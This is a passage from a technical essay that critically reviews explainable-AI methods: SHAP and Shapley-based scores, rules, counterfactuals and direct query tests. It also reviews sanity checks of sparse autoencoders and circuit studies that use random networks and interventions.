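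*Explainable AI needs formalization* applies a different standard. It objects to methods that credit suppressor variables, which are features with no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose x₁ is a useful signal plus some noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. x₂ has no association with the outcome, but changing it changes the output, so it would usually be relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all credit suppressors. Counterfactual explanations do too, even though they contain no scores, so if crediting x₂ is a mistake, the per-feature format isn't the cause.

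### Repairs that change what the scores divide

The Shapley formula divides up whatever quantity we give it, so some of these problems go away if we choose a different quantity.

Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, and four classes numbered 0 to 3. If x₁ is 1, the class is always 1. If x₁ is 0, the class is 0, 2 or 3, depending on the other two features. At (1, 0, 0), x₁ alone determines the class. But if we average the class numbers over all combinations and apply the Shapley formula, x₁ gets −0.04, x₂ gets −0.17 and x₃ gets −0.29, so the only relevant feature has the score closest to zero.

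Averaging class numbers makes little sense if they are only labels, so we can instead set the output to 1 when the class matches the input's class and 0 otherwise. The scores then become 0.5, 0 and 0.

This doesn't help with the alarm. An alarm has only two outputs, so comparing each output with silence just swaps the zeros and ones. Every score changes sign, and the mute switch's score is still the largest in magnitude.

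Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that the scores mislead because the usual formula gives an average output even to sets of features that leave the prediction undecided, as most sets do. We can instead give a set the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. For the alarm, only sets that contain all three sensors get a 1. The Shapley formula then gives each sensor ⅓ and the mute switch 0.

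This works in general. If adding a feature makes a set sufficient, that feature belongs to an abductive explanation. Adding an irrelevant feature therefore never makes a set sufficient, so its score is always zero. Every relevant feature gets a positive score, because removing it from one of its abductive explanations leaves a set that isn't sufficient.

Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper had already proposed a different score with the same two properties, calculated from a list of all the abductive explanations. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) defines sufficiency as keeping the output similar rather than identical, which suits models that return a quantity. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses the same definition (the Banzhaf index is another way to divide credit among players in a game).

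The drawback of such scores is that they can be slow to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that respects relevance can be quick to compute in general. The usual Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly for some classifiers, including decision trees with yes/no features.

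Access to the model's internals can make it easier to prove that a set of features is sufficient. With queries alone, a user may have to try every combination of the other features, and 30 binary features have over a billion combinations. A program that analyzes the model's structure can sometimes prove sufficiency without trying them all.

### Completeness or per-feature scores

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, not all methods that report per-feature scores. The gradient also gives one score per feature, but it isn't complete, and it distinguishes the straight function (slope 1) from the bent one (slope −1).

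The gradient gives the right direction only for small changes. If we lower x from 1, the bent function rises as its slope indicates only until x reaches 0.8. Below about 0.67, the output is lower than it was at the start. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to tell whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. They state this as if one size of change works for a whole class of models, but their proof chooses the size for a single model. A flexible class always contains another model with the same gradient that bends sooner.

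A per-feature score can also measure the effect of a larger change. If the user wants to know what happens when x rises by 0.1, we can report f(1.1) − f(1), which is 0.1 for the straight function and −0.1 for the bent one. This is still one number per feature, and it takes two queries. Such scores won't generally add up to the difference from a baseline, but a user who asks about raising x doesn't need them to.

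So the problem in the theorem is mainly completeness with respect to a distant baseline. But completeness isn't always harmful. The repaired scores for the alarm are complete, because they add up to 1, the difference between fixing every feature and fixing none, and they still give the mute switch zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues also mention a 2022 result by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that depends instead on continuity, meaning that scores change only gradually as the input changes. Advice based on such scores can be bad near a decision boundary, where the right advice may switch suddenly.

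Per-feature scores have a limit of their own when features have to change together. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the exact Shapley values for another function of four features at the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where the output is 0. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, and so does changing x₁ and x₄ together. Any set of changes that includes x₃ and changes the output would also change it without x₃. The table compares three ways of scoring the features.

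| Feature | Shapley value of the output | Effect of changing this feature alone | Shapley value of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.125 | 0 | ⅙ |
| x₂ | −0.333 | 1 | ⅔ |
| x₃ (irrelevant) | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | ⅙ |

The usual Shapley value of x₄ is zero because fixing x₄ raises the average output for some sets of features and lowers it for others, and the effects cancel. A reader would conclude that x₄ doesn't matter and that x₃ does. Testing one feature at a time finds x₂ but misses x₁ and x₄.

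The sufficiency scores pick out the three relevant features, but they don't show that x₁ and x₄ work only as a pair. Someone who saw two scores of ⅙ might change only x₁, find that the output was still 0, and decide that the explanation was wrong. The abductive explanations avoid this by giving two rules. The output is sure to be 0 if x₁ and x₂ are both 0, or if x₂ is 0 and x₄ is 1. A user who can't change x₂ therefore has to break both rules by changing x₁ and x₄.

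## Other outputs from the same access: rules, counterfactuals, interactions and direct tests

If these methods fail because they report per-feature scores, reporting something else should help, even with the same queries to the model. One simple change is to score pairs of features, such as x₁ and x₄ in the last example, as well as single features.

### A score for the pair

Two models take the same two independent bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One model computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The other computes 1 − x₁/2 − x₂/2. We want to explain both models at the input (1, 1).

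| | XOR | 1 − x₁/2 − x₂/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output when we know only that x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP scores | (−0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Output after flipping one bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output after flipping both bits | 0 | 1 |

The predictions and SHAP scores are identical, but to get an output of 1, a user has to flip one input bit for the XOR model and both for the other.

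We can tell the models apart by scoring the pair as well:

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

As before, v(S) is the average output when we know only the features in S. The formula measures the effect the two bits have together beyond what each has alone. For XOR it gives 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and for the other model it gives 0 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0. Knowing one bit of an XOR doesn't change the average output, so each bit's own term is zero and the whole effect belongs to the pair. SHAP splits that −0.5 evenly between the bits, which makes XOR look like an additive function.

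The interaction term needs no extra access, because it uses the same four outputs as the SHAP scores. Researchers have built several versions of SHAP that also score interactions, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

The drawback is the number of terms. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 groups of any size. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The number of groups of k features grows roughly as dᵏ when k is much smaller than d, the number of features.

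An explanation that includes only single-feature and pairwise terms can miss the features' entire effect on the output. Suppose a model returns 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Knowing one or two of the bits leaves the average output at 0.5, so every single and pairwise term is zero, and the triple has a term of 0.5. A reader who saw only the single and pairwise terms would notice a problem, because they add up to 0 while the output is 0.5 above average. Checking the sum of SHAP scores would not reveal the problem, because they add up correctly for any model.

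The number of possible terms matters less if nearly all of them are zero. In the study-room example, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, only two of the seven possible terms are non-zero. A method for long prompts can't compute every term, so it has to rely on nearly all of them being zero. It would poorly describe a model whose behaviour came from thousands of small interactions.

### Rules and counterfactuals

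In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, proposed a method called anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the input we want to explain, such as "if income is above 40,000 and debts are below 5,000, the model approves". The rule's coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. Its precision is the share of those inputs that the model gives the same label as the input we want to explain.

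We can write such rules for the silent alarm from the previous section, which sounds only if the mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors is on.

| Rule for "the alarm is silent" | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors are off | 1/8 | 1 |
| The first two sensors are off | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| The mute switch is off | 1/2 | 5/8 |

The 16 outputs behind this table also gave the mute switch the largest SHAP score. The only rule here without exceptions names the same three sensors as the abductive explanation and omits the switch. Anchors can also have a precision below 1, which we can estimate by querying the model on random inputs that satisfy the rule.

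The ideal counterfactual explanation is the nearest input with a different label, which we find by solving

minimize ‖v‖ subject to label(x₀ + v) ≠ label(x₀)

where x₀ is the original input and v is the change. Counterfactuals also separate the two models of bits. If an output above 0.75 counts as approval, the nearest approved input for XOR flips one bit, while for the additive model it flips both.

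The nearest counterfactual also shows how the model treats every point closer to the input. If the smallest change that gets a rejected applicant's loan approved has length 3, every applicant less than 3 away from them is rejected too. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls the nearest counterfactual a strong counterfactual. It points out that practical algorithms only search locally for some nearby point with a different label, which may not be the nearest, and calls that point a weak counterfactual.

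A weak counterfactual can be correct and still be bad advice. In an example from the 2026 paper, a bank rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year so that she can reapply at 34. She is assuming that $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34 and earns more, and that saving more than that wouldn't hurt, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

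Günther and colleagues illustrate the danger with the decision boundary of a random forest. In their example, a rejected applicant is advised to work more hours, but working even more than advised turns the approval back into a rejection. They concede that a bank might be unlikely to use such an odd model, but the applicant has no way to know whether it does.

### How much an explanation rules out

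The 2025 paper turns this worry into a general test of explanations. It starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The prediction at x₀ rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation then rules out every function that doesn't fit it. The explanation is informative if the remaining class is less complex than the one left by the prediction alone.

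Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels, which is its Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ]

We draw n inputs zᵢ from the data, toss a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in F that best matches these labels. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a class that can match any labels and 0 for a class with only one function.

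For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient identify it exactly, and the complexity falls to 0. If the user knows only that it is a decision tree with at most three levels, a gradient of zero rules out only the trees that have a split exactly at x₀. All the others have a zero gradient there, so the complexity stays the same.

Suppose the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and the sign of its output gives the label. Such trees can fit any labels, so the complexity starts at 1. The user then receives a rule with no exceptions that covers a share c of the inputs. A random input falls under the rule with probability c, and half the time its random label contradicts the rule. None of the remaining trees can match that label, so the best they can do is output a value close to 0. The complexity therefore falls to 1 − c/2, which is about 0.94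 for a rule that covers an eighth of the inputs.

A weak counterfactual doesn't lower the complexity at all, because it fixes the label of one more point, and a deep tree can fit that point along with any others. Günther and colleagues prove the same for the classes of all continuous and all differentiable functions.

Rules that allow exceptions also fail when the tree can have any depth. If a rule has 95% precision, a deep enough tree can have exceptions at exactly the sampled inputs, in leaves so small that they take up almost none of the permitted 5%.

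Marginal SHAP scores fail because they depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. With continuous features, a sampled applicant almost never has exactly the same income or balance as x₀. A deep tree can therefore give the sampled applicants any labels and still produce the required scores. This holds even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature, which have no interactions, so reporting interaction terms wouldn't help.

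Gradients fail on the class of all differentiable functions because the slope of such a function can change arbitrarily close to the input. So scores, rules with exceptions and weak counterfactuals all fail when the model could be almost any function. Changing the format of an explanation doesn't help if it makes no firm claim beyond a single input.

Günther and colleagues' theorems show that these explanations rule out no combination of labels on a random, finite set of other inputs. Their conclusion that, without further assurances, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from such explanations is too strong. If a rule has a precision of 95%, a new applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because the best-fitting function is chosen after the sample is drawn. Exact SHAP scores also reveal the model's average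 output, because they are complete.

The test is also very easy to pass. A rule without exceptions that covers one input in a million counts as informative because it lowers the complexity by 0.0000005. Günther and colleagues accept that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

### What restores the information

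An explanation can become informative either because the user knows that the model is simple or because the explanation comes with a guarantee about a whole region of inputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be | Guarantee that also makes it informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature | The gradient changes slowly near the input (if the slope is limited everywhere) |
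| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth | None proved |
| Rule with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth | The rule has no exceptions |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope | No nearer input has a different label |

(For functions with limited slope, the counterfactual must come with the model's output and not just its label. For trees of limited depth, the results need a large enough sample.)

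A limit on depth helps because it limits the number of leaves. A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight leaves. The prediction takes up one leaf and the counterfactual another, so at most six are left to fit random labels, compared with seven before the user saw the counterfactual.

For gradients, it isn't enough to limit how steep the function is. The slope must also change slowly:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

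Suppose a function of one feature has a slope of 1 at the input and β is 2. The slope must then stay positive until x has risen by 0.5, and raising x by 0.1 must raise the output by 0.09 to 0.11. The bent function from the previous section isn't in this class, because its slope changes abruptly at 0.8.

Real networks may be closer to these simple classes than to the class of all functions. Günther and colleagues cite work on accurate image classifiers with low curvature. But they don't know how small β must be for a gradient to be useful in practice, and a user who sees only the explanation doesn't know β.

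A guarantee about a region avoids the need for such an assumption. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which add these guarantees to an ordinary explanation in plain language. Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data in which sums are in Deutschmarks. The card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. It also gives the conditions:

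- The advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she doesn't open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people she supports might change the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 DM get the same decision and the same advice.

This answers most of the questions that the 32-year-old's counterfactual left open. If the model were erratic, the card would have to give very narrow conditions, and the applicant would see that the advice was fragile. Günther and colleagues also designed a card for medical diagnosis that shows several SHAP explanations and how stable they are. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) also move from single inputs to regions. They argue that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features,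 even with exact computation and independent features.

But queries alone can't establish such a guarantee for an arbitrary function, because however many inputs we test inside a region, the label could change between them. For a decision tree, the provider can read the conditions directly from the splits. So the card is better than a plain counterfactual partly because the provider has access to the model, and comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of changing the format.

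The applicant also has to trust the provider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* considers outsiders who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

### Putting a defined question to the model

A user with a specific question may not need a general explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of asking whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the predicted probability of disease. They propose changing those pixels at random many times and querying the model each time. If the output ever changes, the model is sensitive to the watermark.

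The procedure never raises a false alarm, because the output of a model that ignores the watermark doesn't change. It can miss a real effect if none of the random changes happens to produce it. To limit that risk, we need to know how quickly the output can change. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most t can change the output by at most L × t. If the output moves by ε at some setting of the pixels, it must also have moved at every setting within ε/L of that one. For a single pixel that we vary over a range of width δ, this is an interval of width 2ε/L, so a random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). With p pixels and n queries, the probability of detecting the effect is

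1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

In Bilodeau and colleagues' worked example, L is 1, the pixels vary by up to 5%, and an effect counts if it moves the output by at least 1%. A query then succeeds with probability 0.4 for one pixel, but only about 0.0001 for ten. By their estimate, detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels.

Their formula is too optimistic when the effect peaks at the edge of the tested range, because it assumes that the whole interval lies inside the range and only half of it does. With ten pixels, a random query is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely to hit an effect that peaks in a corner of the range. Spacing the queries evenly instead of drawing them at random avoids this problem. In this example, three evenly spaced values per pixel are enough to put every setting within ε/L of a query.

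| Pixels | Random queries for 90% detection, peak well inside the range | Random queries for 90% detection, peak in a corner | Evenly spaced queries for certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 | 243 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | About 22.5 million | 59,049 |

The work required in all three cases grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no query-based procedure can avoid such growth in the worst case, even with white-box access that returns the model's gradient with every query. The hard case is a model that is flat except for one small bump. Away from the bump, its outputs and gradients are the same as those of a model with no bump.

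The user also needs a value for L, which isn't given for an arbitrary model. Someone who can read a neural network's weights can calculate an upper limit on L, but it may be much larger than the true value. If this limit is ten times too large, the formula for ten pixels gives a number of random queries ten billion times larger.

Even so, the direct test has a clear advantage over attribution. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP with the same limit on L, but repeated querying can get as close to certainty as the number of queries allows. Both methods need only black-box access, so the difference here comes from what the user does with the outputs.

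A direct test can also need few queries when the question is narrow. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers with only about 200 queries for a dataset with ten features. A single SHAP explanation took up to 50,000 (500 subsets times 100 background rows). The experiments didn't test the two approaches against each other, though, because they used the direct test's results to grade the attributions.

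A direct test works only if someone has thought of the question. Nobody would test a text classifier for its reaction to the word "Posting" without some reason to suspect that the word mattered. In the LIME paper's example, that reason came from a list of per-feature scores. A user could then check by deleting the word and querying the model again.

Explanations may not provide these hints reliably, whatever their format. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data to be sure that their models relied on those signals. They then tested whether explanations would expose a signal that the user didn't know about. They tested feature attribution, concept activation, which measures a model's reliance on a concept that a person has chosen, and training point ranking, which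 lists the training examples most relevant to a prediction. They concluded that all three may be ineffective for this purpose.

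## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks

The scores, rules and counterfactuals in the previous sections all describe a model in terms of its inputs. Someone who thinks that explaining a model requires knowing its internal computation would expect them to fall short, however well we compute them. Mechanistic interpretability lets us test this view because it describes a network in terms of internal units. A unit might respond to legal language or to kindness, so these descriptions can cover a wider range of concepts than a list of words or pixels.

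### From activations to labelled units

Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so we can't tell from it alone which one is present.

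A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the concepts. It takes the activations h of one layer and computes a code c, with one number per unit:

c = ReLU(W h + b)

It then rebuilds the activations from the code. Each unit has a direction, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up these directions, multiplied by the numbers in the code (plus a constant). Training adjusts the SAE to minimize

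‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ cⱼ

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large codes, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest numbers.

In the example, suppose W contains the three directions and b is zero. If the activations are (2, 0), the products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0). If the first two concepts are each present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two concepts but at half their strength. The method therefore depends on few concepts being active at once.

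A real SAE can have tens of thousands of units, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model reads the passages in which a unit is most active and writes a short description. To grade the description, a language model uses it to predict where the unit is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions, called the automated interpretability score, and the quality of the reconstruction are two common measures of an SAE.

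### Attribution between internal units

Circuit tracing tries to show how such units combine to produce an output. It often uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, so researchers can substitute them for the layer. Researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt that connects the prompt's words to active units, and those units to later units and possible next words.

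Each connection's score is typically the first unit's activation multiplied by the strength of its link to the second unit. If we hold the network's attention pattern fixed, the scores entering a unit add up to its total input, apart from constants and reconstruction error. This is the completeness property that SHAP and Integrated Gradients have for input features. Researchers then delete the weakest connections to make the graph readable.

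The graph therefore still uses per-feature scores, but the features are internal units instead of words or pixels. It is also a pointwise explanation, since it describes one prompt. Unlike a list of input scores, it includes the intermediate steps. But a score between two units can still mislead a reader who uses it to predict the effect of a large change in the first unit.

### Good labels for random networks

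Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the randomization test for saliency maps to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on five versions of the model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
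- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received new random noise in place of every word's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

Each SAE had 64 times as many units as the layer had activations, with 32 units active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen units per SAE, then used the labels to predict which of the marked words activated each unit.

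For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed with model size. On the reconstruction measures, the random networks were also generally closer to the trained one than to the control.

Two examples help explain this. In the untrained version of the largest model, one unit was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A unit in one of the random versions was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

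A random network can support such units because it gives different words different activations. If the activations are a sum of concept directions, h = Σ aⱼdⱼ, multiplying by any matrix M gives M h = Σ aⱼ(M dⱼ), which contains the same concepts at the same strengths but in new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy models that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

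A label such as "the word 'trainers'" is correct, because the unit does respond to that word. This failure therefore differs from that of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps ignored the network's last layers. But the random network had learned nothing, so an accurate label is not evidence that a unit plays a part in a learned computation.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a different control in which the language model was trained but part of the SAE was random. Their main experiments used SAEs that turned the 2,304 activations of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into 73,728 units.

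One baseline fixed every unit's direction at random (a frozen decoder). Another fixed the weights that determine when each unit is active (a frozen encoder). A soft-frozen decoder let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows the results for one type of SAE with about 160 active units. Probing uses the single most relevant unit to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing changes units to try to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris.

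| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also got 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

Across three layers of two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Their headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline and their headline editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does as well on every measure.

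The raw scores also make some baselines look better than they are. The editing score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, scoring about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than no edit.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions almost certainly don't include any given concept exactly, but a direction can still get much closer to one than a random direction typically would. When they raised the minimum similarity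 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 limit to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

Interpretability scores depend on when a unit is active, and both decoder baselines could still learn when to activate their units. The frozen encoder is a better control for this measure. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Still, some random directions in a trained model's activations correspond to something a language model can describe.

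### Whether the tools or the metrics failed

Both teams fault the metrics used to evaluate SAEs. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Heap and colleagues have some evidence for this reading. They measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had units that were active on many different words and still had accurate labels. The SAEs therefore differed between trained and random models in a way that the average scores did not show. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in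 one-layer language models and in models that play chess.

But Korznikov and colleagues also show that SAEs themselves can fail to recover known directions. They created artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right number of units. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

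In this experiment the SAEs missed most of the concepts, and this did not show up in the reconstruction score. Rare concepts could matter most to someone looking for dangerous behaviour. But the artificial data had no correlations between concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model.

Other methods have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. In the paper's own example, a probe was trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights for 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe predicted whether the sentences were positive or negative better than chance, because the activations still carry information about which words a sentence contains.

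The paper also cites studies in which circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of random networks. Causal abstraction matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a stronger result. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

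### Checking a claim by changing the units

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the description. An interpretability score mainly tests the description. Researchers can validate a claim that certain units cause a behaviour by changing those units and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

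Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, make it a central argument for mechanistic work that it produces claims an experiment can refute. They contrast it with LIME and SHAP, which they call "correlational". The contrast is unfair because LIME and SHAP also run experiments, but on the inputs. White-box access adds the ability to experiment on the steps between input and output.

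Yavuz (2026) reports such an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using ordinary neurons instead of SAE units. He gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that requires finding the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then that character's enemy (Scar). For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone (in this example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

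If these neurons help the model get from Simba to Scar, the change should make it answer "Simba". Across the three models, the change made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

To choose the neurons, Yavuz first ranked them by

(old activation − new activation) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and m is the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate one. This resembles Gradient × Input, with neurons as the features and the new activation as the baseline. He then measured the real effect of the 300 highest-ranked neurons, one at a time, before settling on 12. Attribution supplied the candidates and the intervention tested them, much as a user of LIME might notice the word "Posting" and then delete it.

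The intervention shows that the neurons matter, but it is weaker evidence of what they represent. When Yavuz instead copied activations from an unrelated two-step question, the preference for the right answer typically still fell by 85–92%. Much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate answer.

Another of his experiments shows how much the choice of replacement value for a neuron matters. He set 12 selected neurons to zero while a model chose between two capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, and the result held on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the preference didn't change. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so they couldn't have carried information about Paris in particular.

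Choosing a replacement value for a neuron raises the same baseline problem as SHAP. Setting the neuron to zero is like comparing an image with a black one, while using its value from another prompt is like filling in a feature from background data. Zero can also be off-distribution, since the neurons typically had activations with a magnitude of about 2.5 and rarely moved far from their averages.

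Someone with full access to the model still has to choose what to compare a unit with. The first comparison here shows whether the model depends on the neurons at all, and the second shows whether the neurons distinguish one question from another.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A successful intervention on a group of units doesn't show that the group is the only explanation. Suppose a later unit computes min(1, a₁ + a₂), with a₁ = a₂ = 1. Either unit alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so a researcher could report a circuit that contains only the first or only the second. The gradient is zero for both because their sum is above 1, so ranking units by gradient would miss them, as would removing them one at a time.

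Yavuz looked for such alternatives by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although he chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

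Per-neuron scores summarized the effects of these groups fairly well. The sum of the measured effects of single neurons accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets, though subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum predicted. The scores didn't show which neurons could be removed without much effect, since that depends on which others remain.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found more extreme ambiguity in very small networks that compute logical functions. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, so we can't choose between them by how well they fit.

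Circuits also differ between models that behave alike. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their training seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at predicting which of two people a sentence should mention next. The smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carried the answer had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

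In each of the five other models, exactly one pair of heads was enough. So the smallest circuit can be unique within a model even when it differs between models. Its size also depends on how often a set of heads must succeed to count. With a threshold of 95%, the five models needed either two or three heads.

He and colleagues suggest testing a precise claim, such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer", instead of trying to measure the whole mechanism. They measure how hard a claim is to establish by D\*, the information that one experiment gives, on average, for telling the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. To limit the chance of a false claim to α, a researcher needs at least

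log(1/α) / D\*

experiments on average. If α is 0.05 and D\* is 0.1, that is about 30. If D\* is zero, no number is enough.

They registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with predictions of how many interventions each claim would take. They established 220 of the claims, and the number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89%. This is good evidence that interventions can settle well-defined questions about a network's internals, but it doesn't show that a readable account of everything the network does is possible.

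### The case for looking inside, and the case against

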